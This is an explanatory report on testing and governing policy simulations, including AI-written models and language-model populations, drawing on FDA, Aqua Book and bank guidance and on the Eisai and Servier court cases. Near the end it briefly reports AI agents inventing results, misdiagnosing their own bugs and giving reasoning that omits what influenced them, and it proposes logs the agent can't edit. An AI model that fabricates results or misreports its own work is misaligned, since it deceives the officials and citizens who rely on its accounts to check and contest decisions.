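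When a choice depends on values, the council needs to see the result under each rival view. Averaging the three dollar values for the flood barrier would give about $30 million and a recommendation not to build, but would hide that the answer changes between 2% and 3%. It is more useful to know that the barrier pays for itself at any rate below about 2.65%, because the councillors then only have to agree on whether the rate should be above or below that figure. Five contested choices with three options each give 243 combinations. An agent can run them all and tell the council which choices would change the decision.

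## How much testing a decision requires

Nobody can run every test on every model, and for many models doing so would waste effort. Official standards for drugs, banks and British government analysis share the rule that a model needs stronger evidence the more it influences a decision and the more harm a wrong decision would do.

Suppose a test costs $30,000 and would cut the chance that a model's answer is badly wrong from 20% to 10%. If officials will follow the model's answer whatever it is, and a mistake would cost $1 million, the test prevents an average loss of $100,000 and is worth running. If they have so much other evidence that a wrong answer would mislead them only one time in ten, the test prevents an average loss of $10,000, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth running.

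### A procedure from medicine

One detailed procedure comes from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed its main ideas for a draft guidance document, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. One of the FDA's invented examples is Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In past trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out those who can go home. The FDA recommends seven steps:

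1. State the question. Here it is which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital.
2. Define the model's role, which the FDA calls its context of use. The model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory results and other baseline information, and nothing else determines who goes home.
3. Rate the risk by combining the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, so the risk is high.
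4. Plan the tests and set the standard the model must meet. The plan should explain how the test data were kept apart from the data used to build the model.
5. Run the tests.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Judge whether the model is adequate for its role. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the proposed use.

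In the FDA's other example, an AI system checks how full each vial of Drug B is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the system's influence low and the overall risk medium. Other evidence can therefore lower the risk even if the model doesn't improve, as long as that evidence doesn't share the model's faults.

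V&V 40 gives more guidance on setting test goals. It divides testing into factors such as software quality, the accuracy of the inputs, and how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use. For each factor, the modeller lists possible levels of rigour and chooses one that suits the risk.

The procedure still leaves a lot to judgement. The FDA's examples stop after step 3 and don't show how accurate the model for Drug A would have to be, because the right tests depend on the details of each case. Officials could also play down a model's influence by calling it one input among many. Its influence was high if they would have decided differently had the model produced the opposite result.

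The FDA's guidance on device models has been final since November 2023. A broader document, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), became final in June 2026. It also draws on V&V 40, and it covers agent-based models and AI. The guidance on AI for drugs was still a draft at the end of June 2026, when the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* listed only the version from January 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have made its plans for AI uncertain. Even the final documents are not binding, and they apply to medical products, so a government would have to adapt them for policy simulations.

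### Britain's rail franchise and the Aqua Book

Britain tightened its rules after an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to take over the West Coast rail franchise from Virgin Trains. Bidders had to promise a loan that would protect taxpayers if the franchise ran into trouble, and officials calculated its size with a model built for another purpose. They also confused figures that allowed for inflation with figures that did not, which made the loans too small. Virgin went to court, officials found the errors while preparing their defence, and the government cancelled the competition that October. A parliamentary committee put the cost to taxpayers at at least £50 million.

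The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review the models that departments relied on. His 2013 review found about 500 that were critical to their work. It recommended making one senior official responsible for each model and testing each in proportion to its risk. HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015) turned the recommendations into guidance for analysts.

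The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), names four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what it is for.
- The analyst designs it, carries it out and tests it.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's tests and runs more if necessary.
- The approver confirms that the work has had enough checking.

One person may hold several roles in a quick or simple project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of checking depends on factors such as the analysis's complexity, its effect on the public, whether its method is new and how much the decision relies on it. Anyone reusing an old model must check that its method and data suit the new question, a step the rail officials got wrong.

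The book treats AI models as "black boxes", whose workings people can't easily see or understand, so it puts more weight on the design and on expert checks of the output. It also recommends automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and regular reviews in case the model becomes less accurate as conditions change. This advice suits a language-model population. An AI-written model is different because a person can read its code, but the book's advice to test new methods more heavily would still apply. A second AI agent could help the assurer but not replace them, since the book expects a named individual to be accountable for each role.

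Departments should also publish a list of their critical models at least once a year. They can leave out a model for reasons such as national security or the risk that people would change their behaviour if they knew about it. The last exemption could cover many epidemic models, including some that most need outside scrutiny.

Guidance of this kind reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In 2023 the Department for Education used the wrong pupil numbers and overstated school funding for the following year by about £370 million. The Government Analysis Function presents the department's response as a good example because the department published an independent review of what had gone wrong.

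### What banks do

American bank supervisors have had guidance on model risk since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents that the new guidance rescinded, including one from 1997.

Governments could borrow the idea of "effective challenge", which means that critics of a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but without it, a junior analyst who finds a serious fault in a model that a minister has already quoted may be unable to get the fault fixed.

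The other idea is the model inventory, a record of every model a bank uses or is developing. It should help the bank understand the risk from each model and from all of them together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. A government's inventory could also record which language model wrote each program. Officials would then know which policies to re-examine if one of those language models turned out to make a particular mistake.

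The new guidance is limited in force and scope. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about both. The guidance would probably still cover a conventional credit model written by an AI agent, because the finished product is an ordinary statistical model, but it probably would not cover a set of simulated borrowers run by a language model.

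### The American order on "gold standard science"

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed in May 2025, applies to research that federal agencies produce or use. Agencies must generally publish the data and models, including source code, behind research that is likely to have a substantial effect on important policies. The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely scenarios and criticises their past use of RCP8.5, the old high-emissions scenario.

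Publishing code would remove the main obstacle Henderson and colleagues met when they tried to reproduce pandemic models. Critics of the order object mainly to how it is enforced. A political appointee in each agency oversees complaints that staff have broken the rules, and these complaints can lead to disciplinary action and corrections to scientific findings. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that appointees could use these powers to suppress results they disliked.

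The danger is real, because every model has uncertain assumptions and someone who dislikes its answer can always object to one. The bank supervisors' standard calls for challengers with standing, expertise and independence. A political appointee has the standing but may lack the other two. The order's rule on unlikely scenarios also needs care, because a city designing a flood barrier has good reason to consider unlikely disasters. The order does allow agencies to use such scenarios when they are relevant to the decision.

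### One model, three uses

Suppose an AI agent writes the small city's epidemic model. The council could use it in three ways:

| Use | Influence | Harm if wrong | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a briefing that experts will rewrite | Low | Low | Basic code checks; a second person checks the inputs and the text |
| Set hospital stocks for the next month | Medium | Medium | All of the above; forecasts scored on past outbreaks, then week by week |
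| Decide whether to close schools | High | High | All of the above; evidence on what closures do; sensitivity analysis; a rival model from an independent team |

The code checks for the briefing take minutes. The larger danger is that somebody later uses a draft figure to make a decision. The council can reduce this risk by stating on the document what the figures are for and when they expire.

When a hospital uses a forecast to decide how much to stock, the test should match that use. If being one treatment short does nine times as much harm as having one left over, the hospital should order enough to have a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, chance of meeting demand. The test should therefore mainly check that demand exceeds the model's 90% quantile about one week in ten.

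The council could set a pass mark before testing the model on 20 weeks from earlier outbreaks. If it rejects the model when demand exceeds the 90% quantile in five or more of those weeks, it has about a 4% chance of rejecting a reliable model and a 76% chance of rejecting one whose "90%" quantile covers demand only 70% of the time. These figures assume that errors in different weeks are unrelated. Errors in neighbouring weeks are often related, so the council should spread the test weeks across several outbreaks.

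A model that passes this test may still be unfit for a decision about schools. The two versions that fit the same early growth, with $R_0 = 2$ and $R_0 = 1.5$, would serve the hospital equally well. Now suppose that closing schools would block 30% of transmission, and that schools stay closed throughout the epidemic:

| | Share ever infected, schools open | Share ever infected, schools closed |
|---|---|---|
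| $R_0 = 2$ | 80% | 51% |
| $R_0 = 1.5$ | 58% | 9% |

To tell the versions apart, the council needs to know how long people stay infectious. It also needs evidence for the 30%, from contact surveys or earlier closures, since children out of school may meet elsewhere. The independent team should make its own assumptions about behaviour and not use the same AI agent. Before seeing the results, councillors should decide how much lost schooling they would accept to prevent a given amount of illness.

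If the evidence is insufficient, the council can use the model to answer a narrower question. To stop the epidemic from growing, transmission would have to fall by 50% in one version of the model and by 33% in the other. A 30% cut is too small in both, so if the council trusts the 30% figure, it can conclude that closing schools alone would not stop the epidemic from growing. It could also close schools for two weeks and collect data on contacts before deciding whether to continue.

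### When there is no time

Emergencies may not leave time for full testing. If infections double every week, a council that spends a week on testing will have twice as many infections when it acts. A test is then worth running only if it is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh the harm caused by the delay.

Existing guidance allows for urgent cases. The Federal Reserve and its fellow supervisors accept that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete. They say the bank should then tell users about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts short of time to deal with the largest risks first and tell the commissioner what remains.

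It is better to do most of the testing before the emergency. In an ordinary year, a health department can check a model's code, have a second team rebuild the model, and try it on past epidemics. It can also appoint the reviewers and rehearse with an invented outbreak. When a real outbreak begins, the reviewers can concentrate on the new data and parameters, as the Aqua Book recommends for repeat runs of the same analysis.

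A drug manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make to an AI model without asking first. A city could similarly approve its epidemic model for any $R_0$ between 1.2 and 4 and any infectious period between 3 and 14 days. An AI agent could then set up a run within those limits on the day it was needed. Using the model for a disease spread by mosquitoes would require a new review, because the model doesn't include mosquitoes.

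A model can be ready to use before it has been tested. The program behind Report 9 existed before the pandemic, but outsiders could not examine a public version until after the government had acted. Testing the program in advance would not have corrected the report's $R_0$ of 2.4, because that figure would have been well within the city's approved range. The reviewers would still have to compare each new estimate with the incoming data.

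Approval should also expire and apply only to a particular version and use. For a language-model population, it would lapse when the company updated or retired the language model. For an AI-written model, it would lapse if the agent rewrote the program, even to improve it. In an emergency, having the agent configure an approved model is therefore usually safer than having it write a new one.

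## Who answers for a simulation and how it can be challenged

Suppose the small city closes its schools because a simulation projects that only 9% of residents will then catch the disease, but 51% do. The AI agent that wrote the model had assumed that people stay infectious for five days, when the true figure was ten. Both values fitted the early case counts, so nobody noticed the error.

At least five parties contributed to this mistake, and each has someone else to blame:

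| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | How the agent fills gaps in a request | The terms of use told customers to check the output |
| Operator, who ran the agent | The request, and which runs to pass on | The agent chose five days without being asked |
| Commissioning department | The question, the budget and the deadline | An independent reviewer approved the model |
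| Reviewer | The checks | The department asked for a check of the code, not the epidemiology |
| Political leader | The decision | The experts recommended it |

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that simulations can appeal to politicians partly because they spread responsibility for decisions. The people affected may never learn who made a decision or how.

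Some of these defences are fair. A reviewer hired only to check code is not responsible for the infectious period, but the official who set such a narrow task may be. A reasonable division would make the leader answer for the decision, including the choice to rely on a model. A named official would answer for whether the model suited the question, the operator for the request and the runs, and the reviewer for the agreed checks. The developer would answer for faults it knew about and for changes it made without telling customers. The agent can't take on these duties, because nobody can dismiss it or make it pay compensation. This division is useful only if an outsider can find out who, or what, chose the five-day infectious period.

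### "Following the science"

British ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of their 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. It implied that scientists agreed and that their advice had settled the policy, although ministers were also weighing economic and social effects. The minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the government, gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions.

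Scientists were blamed for how politicians used their work. In autumn 2020 the government justified a second lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios, which described what could happen without countermeasures. When the outcome was different, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for making bad predictions.

The advisers often didn't know what ministers wanted or what they did with the advice. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the Inquiry that modellers had been slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because they were unsure whether lockdowns would be politically acceptable.

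Outsiders knew even less at first, because the established practice was to keep SAGE's minutes secret until an emergency was over. The government released the first papers on 20 March 2020 and all the minutes to date on 29 May, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

The government never published its economic advice in the same way, and there was less analysis to publish. The Treasury did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Its chief economic adviser told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns. In September 2020 a briefing for the chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the economic effects of rejecting it. Angela McLean, a co-chair of the government's modelling committee, was alarmed when the Treasury modified a simple epidemic model intended for teaching. She had already found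 serious flaws in another Treasury model. An AI agent would make it easier for any department to modify models in this way, even if it had nobody who could check the changes.

Hallett recommended that in a major emergency, governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, along with the minutes of expert groups. Exceptions would need a good reason, such as national security, personal safety or commercial confidentiality. She also called for minutes that state how confident the experts are, training for ministers in what models can do, and a Treasury able to model the alternatives from the start.

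The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) broadly agrees with the recommendations but is weak on publication. It cites 2024 guidance that SAGE's papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate", and makes no specific promise about economic modelling. The government of the day would decide what to release after considering the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. There is a case for caution about immature advice, although governments often act on such advice in the first weeks. Public opinion is a much worse criterion, because a government could use it to withhold a model whose results would be unpopular.

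### A working copy of the model

Someone who can read about a model may still be unable to test it. The English Court of Appeal considered this problem in 2008, in a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aricept. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, had recommended against prescribing it to patients with mild disease. NICE relied on a computer model that estimated the cost of each extra year of healthy life. NICE normally accepted treatments that cost less than about £20,000 per extra healthy year and rejected most above £30,000, so a modest change in an assumption could decide whether it accepted a drug.

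Eisai, which marketed Aricept, received a read-only copy of the model. According to CaseMine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, the company could see the formulas and data but could not rerun the model with different assumptions. NICE argued that this was enough and that checking the model's quality was its own job. It also said that the university that built the model had a right to confidentiality, and that releasing a working copy would add two to three months to the process.

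The court ruled for Eisai. It held, in the judgment quoted in *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, that the read-only copy put companies at a significant disadvantage in challenging something central to the decision. It also held that judges should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations outweigh fairness. The court rejected the confidentiality argument because the health secretary had paid for the model and the contract contained no duty of secrecy that would prevent its release. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that the court gave companies and other consultees 42 days to examine the working model and respond. The existing guidance stayed in force. NICE then accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

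The ruling did not create a right to a working copy of every government model. *A model consultation?* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) quotes the court's description of its judgment as applying established principles to a particular context. It counted in Eisai's favour that NICE's process was unusually open and its decisions had large consequences. easyJet lost a similar argument the year after the ruling. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, the aviation regulator had obtained late information about Gatwick airport's security costs and had not let airlines comment on it. The Court of Appeal rejected easyJet's claim that this was unfair.

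A model can be hard to disclose when part of it belongs to someone else. In the High Court case *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* (2009), which concerned an osteoporosis drug, NICE's model used fracture-risk equations that a professor had supplied in confidence. NICE released no copy of the model, because even a read-only one would have allowed people to work out the equations. Its own committee members had never seen the model. The judge held that NICE could, exceptionally, promise confidentiality, but must then take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose. NICE had not done so. The professor had offered to meet its chief executive to discuss terms, but no meeting took place.

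Servier, the drug's maker, also complained that NICE had left out evidence. In an analysis that European regulators had accepted, high-risk women taking the drug had 36% fewer hip fractures, but NICE assumed a reduction of only 15%. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the Court of Appeal ruled for the company because NICE had not adequately explained why it used the lower figure, and NICE had to decide again. The judges did not rule that 36% was correct. English courts mostly examine whether the process was fair and properly explained, and leave the science to the experts.

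A department could release an AI-written model as easily as NICE could release its own. A simulated population that runs on a closed language model would be harder to release. A transcript of its answers is like Eisai's read-only copy, because a reader can see what each simulated household answered but can't change a question and ask again. A transcript may not be enough when a consultation depends on the simulation, by the reasoning in Eisai's case. The department might at least have to ask the AI company to give challengers access, if a court followed the reasoning in Servier's case. Neither case involved a language model, so a court could take a different view.

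### How American courts review models

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to regulations, has applied this test to models for decades. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the court held that an agency may use a predictive model if it explains the assumptions and method, and that the agency must fully defend the model if someone challenges it.

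Two later cases show how an agency's use of a model can fail in court. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the court found it arbitrary for the Environmental Protection Agency to apply a general model of air pollution to a chemical whose known behaviour did not fit the model. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), the court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the agency had justified longer hours with a model of crash risk without giving the public a chance to comment on the model's method.

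American judges therefore look at whether a model fits its subject as well as whether the process was fair. They still give agencies considerable leeway, especially on predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge, and they normally consider only the record the agency had when it decided. If an AI agent ran 100 versions of a model and the agency's file contains one, the court may never learn about the other 99. Agencies can also skip public comment in some emergencies, when there is the least time to test a model.

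### Three preconditions

Court cases usually come after a decision, but Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want governments to meet three conditions before using language-model populations in consequential decisions.

They first argue that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Records of a group's past behaviour may reflect discriminatory policies, so a simulation can match those records and still misrepresent the group. Once its output enters an official file, later models may be calibrated against it. Such a simulation should have a significant role only if the developers have tested it against the community's own accounts, worked with the community to produce the calibration data, and disclosed which differences between people the model can't capture. Otherwise, the developers should leave the group out and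 say so prominently.

The next condition is that the people being simulated take part. They should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. They should also help test it, receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation. In a simulation of rent support, for instance, tenants might point out that moving house also means changing schools, which a model based on rents and incomes would miss.

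Luo and colleagues' last condition is accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. People affected by the simulation need a defined way to contest it. Developers should publish and keep up to date a report on who built the simulation, how they tested it, who should interpret it and how governments have used it.

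Independent validation is the condition most worth adopting at once, because a department that wants a particular answer has a reason to choose an easy test. The rules on participation need more work. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. But people can be wrong about their own behaviour, and may overstate how far they would comply with quarantine. A divergence is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model or the reports are wrong. The paper also doesn't explain who would speak for a group whose members disagree.

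### Cost, secrecy and delay

Officials could reasonably object that all this is expensive, mainly because reading the records, meeting residents and answering objections take people's time. Computing is a small part of the cost, since saving an agent's runs is cheap. Officials can match the effort to the decision, as the official testing standards already do.

Challenging a simulation also costs money. Eisai could afford experts to examine NICE's model, but a tenants' association usually can't. AI agents could narrow this gap by letting the association re-run a model with its own assumptions for a few dollars, but people could also use them to send a department thousands of machine-written complaints. To protect itself, the department could require anyone making a technical objection to identify the disputed input, give a reason for changing it and show how the change affects the answer.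 It could then check most of these objections automatically. People should still be able to object in ordinary language to the question or the values behind it, and a publicly funded reviewer could turn those objections into model runs.

Some secrecy is justified. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation that reveals weak points in an evacuation plan could also show an attacker where to cause the most harm. This risk is in tension with their call for published reports. As a compromise, the professor in the Servier case suggested showing the confidential material to named people who promised not to pass it on. A department could do the same in a secure room, and publish the tests and conclusions without the dangerous details. Some of the scientists who advised on the pandemic received death threats, so the public record could name the senior officials responsible and leave out others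 at risk, whose names an auditor would still hold.

In an emergency, the strongest objection to inviting challenges before acting is the delay. If infections double every week, a city that waited 42 days for comments, as in Eisai's case, would have 64 times as many infections when it acted. It could instead act first, release the working model the same day, and set a date to review the decision in light of any challenges. The review would come too late for anyone harmed by the first decision, but it could improve the next one. The objection is much weaker for a carbon price or a flood barrier, where a few months seldom matter.

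### What the record must contain

For an outsider to contest an AI-run simulation, the record should contain at least:

- the policy question, and the names or roles of those who commissioned, ran, reviewed and approved the work
- every instruction given to the agent, including requests that someone later reworded or abandoned, with the exact version of the language model and the tools it could use
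- every run, including failed and discarded ones, with its settings, random seed and results
- a working copy of the program, its data and its software environment
- the source of each important assumption, whether a person or the agent chose it, and the reasons for rejecting other evidence
- the tests, the pass marks set beforehand, the results and any unresolved objections from reviewers
- the advice that reached the decision-maker, what the decision-maker did with it, and how and by when people can challenge it

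A language-model population also needs the description of each simulated person, the full set of answers and, if the licence allows, a stored copy of the model.

With this record, a resident of the small city could look up the infectious period and see that the agent had supplied the value of five days. The discarded runs might include one with ten days. The resident could enter that value in the working copy, recalibrate the model to the early case counts and see the projected total rise from 9% to 51%. The resident could also check whether the reviewer had raised the problem and whether anyone had told the council.

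If the agent writes this history itself, the account can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of its work, because it is also generated text. The Kansas State University agent that misdiagnosed its own bug could have written a convincing summary, and so could the agents that invented results under pressure to confirm a finding.

Even an agent's step-by-step reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a department can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

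The software around the agent should record each instruction, file change and run as it happens, in a place the agent can't edit. The department can also compute a hash of the log, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and lodge it with an outside auditor each day. Recomputing the hash later would then show whether the log had been changed. These records wouldn't expose an analyst who tried 50 versions on a private account and then repeated the best one officially. An auditor could compare the log with the AI company's usage records for the department's accounts, but only rules and penalties can address the use of private ones. The agent's own description of its work is still a useful guide to a long log, provided that the reader can check each statement against the log.

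### Algorithm registers

Several governments already publish registers of the algorithms they use. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government departments, covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. An entry identifies the senior person responsible and any outside supplier. It also describes the tool's purpose, data and role in decisions, along with the human oversight, main risks and any way to appeal. The Netherlands has a national register with similar aims, and American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses.

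Citizens need to know that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, and they can learn this from these registers. But the registers describe tools in general, while a challenge to a policy concerns particular runs. The American inventory entry for the CDC's forecasting centre, for example, does not list any decision that the centre's models changed. The British standard calls for a description of how a tool works and what data it uses, but not for every instruction, the discarded runs or a working copy.

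Registers also suit tools that stay in use for months or years. An agent can build a model for one decision in an afternoon, and the department may be finished with it before anyone writes an entry. Governments could fix this by giving every simulation that influences a major decision its own entry, dated and linked to the full record. The entry could be short, and an agent could draft it from the log. If officials had to withhold part of the record, they would state in the entry what was missing, who decided to withhold it and when they would review that choice.
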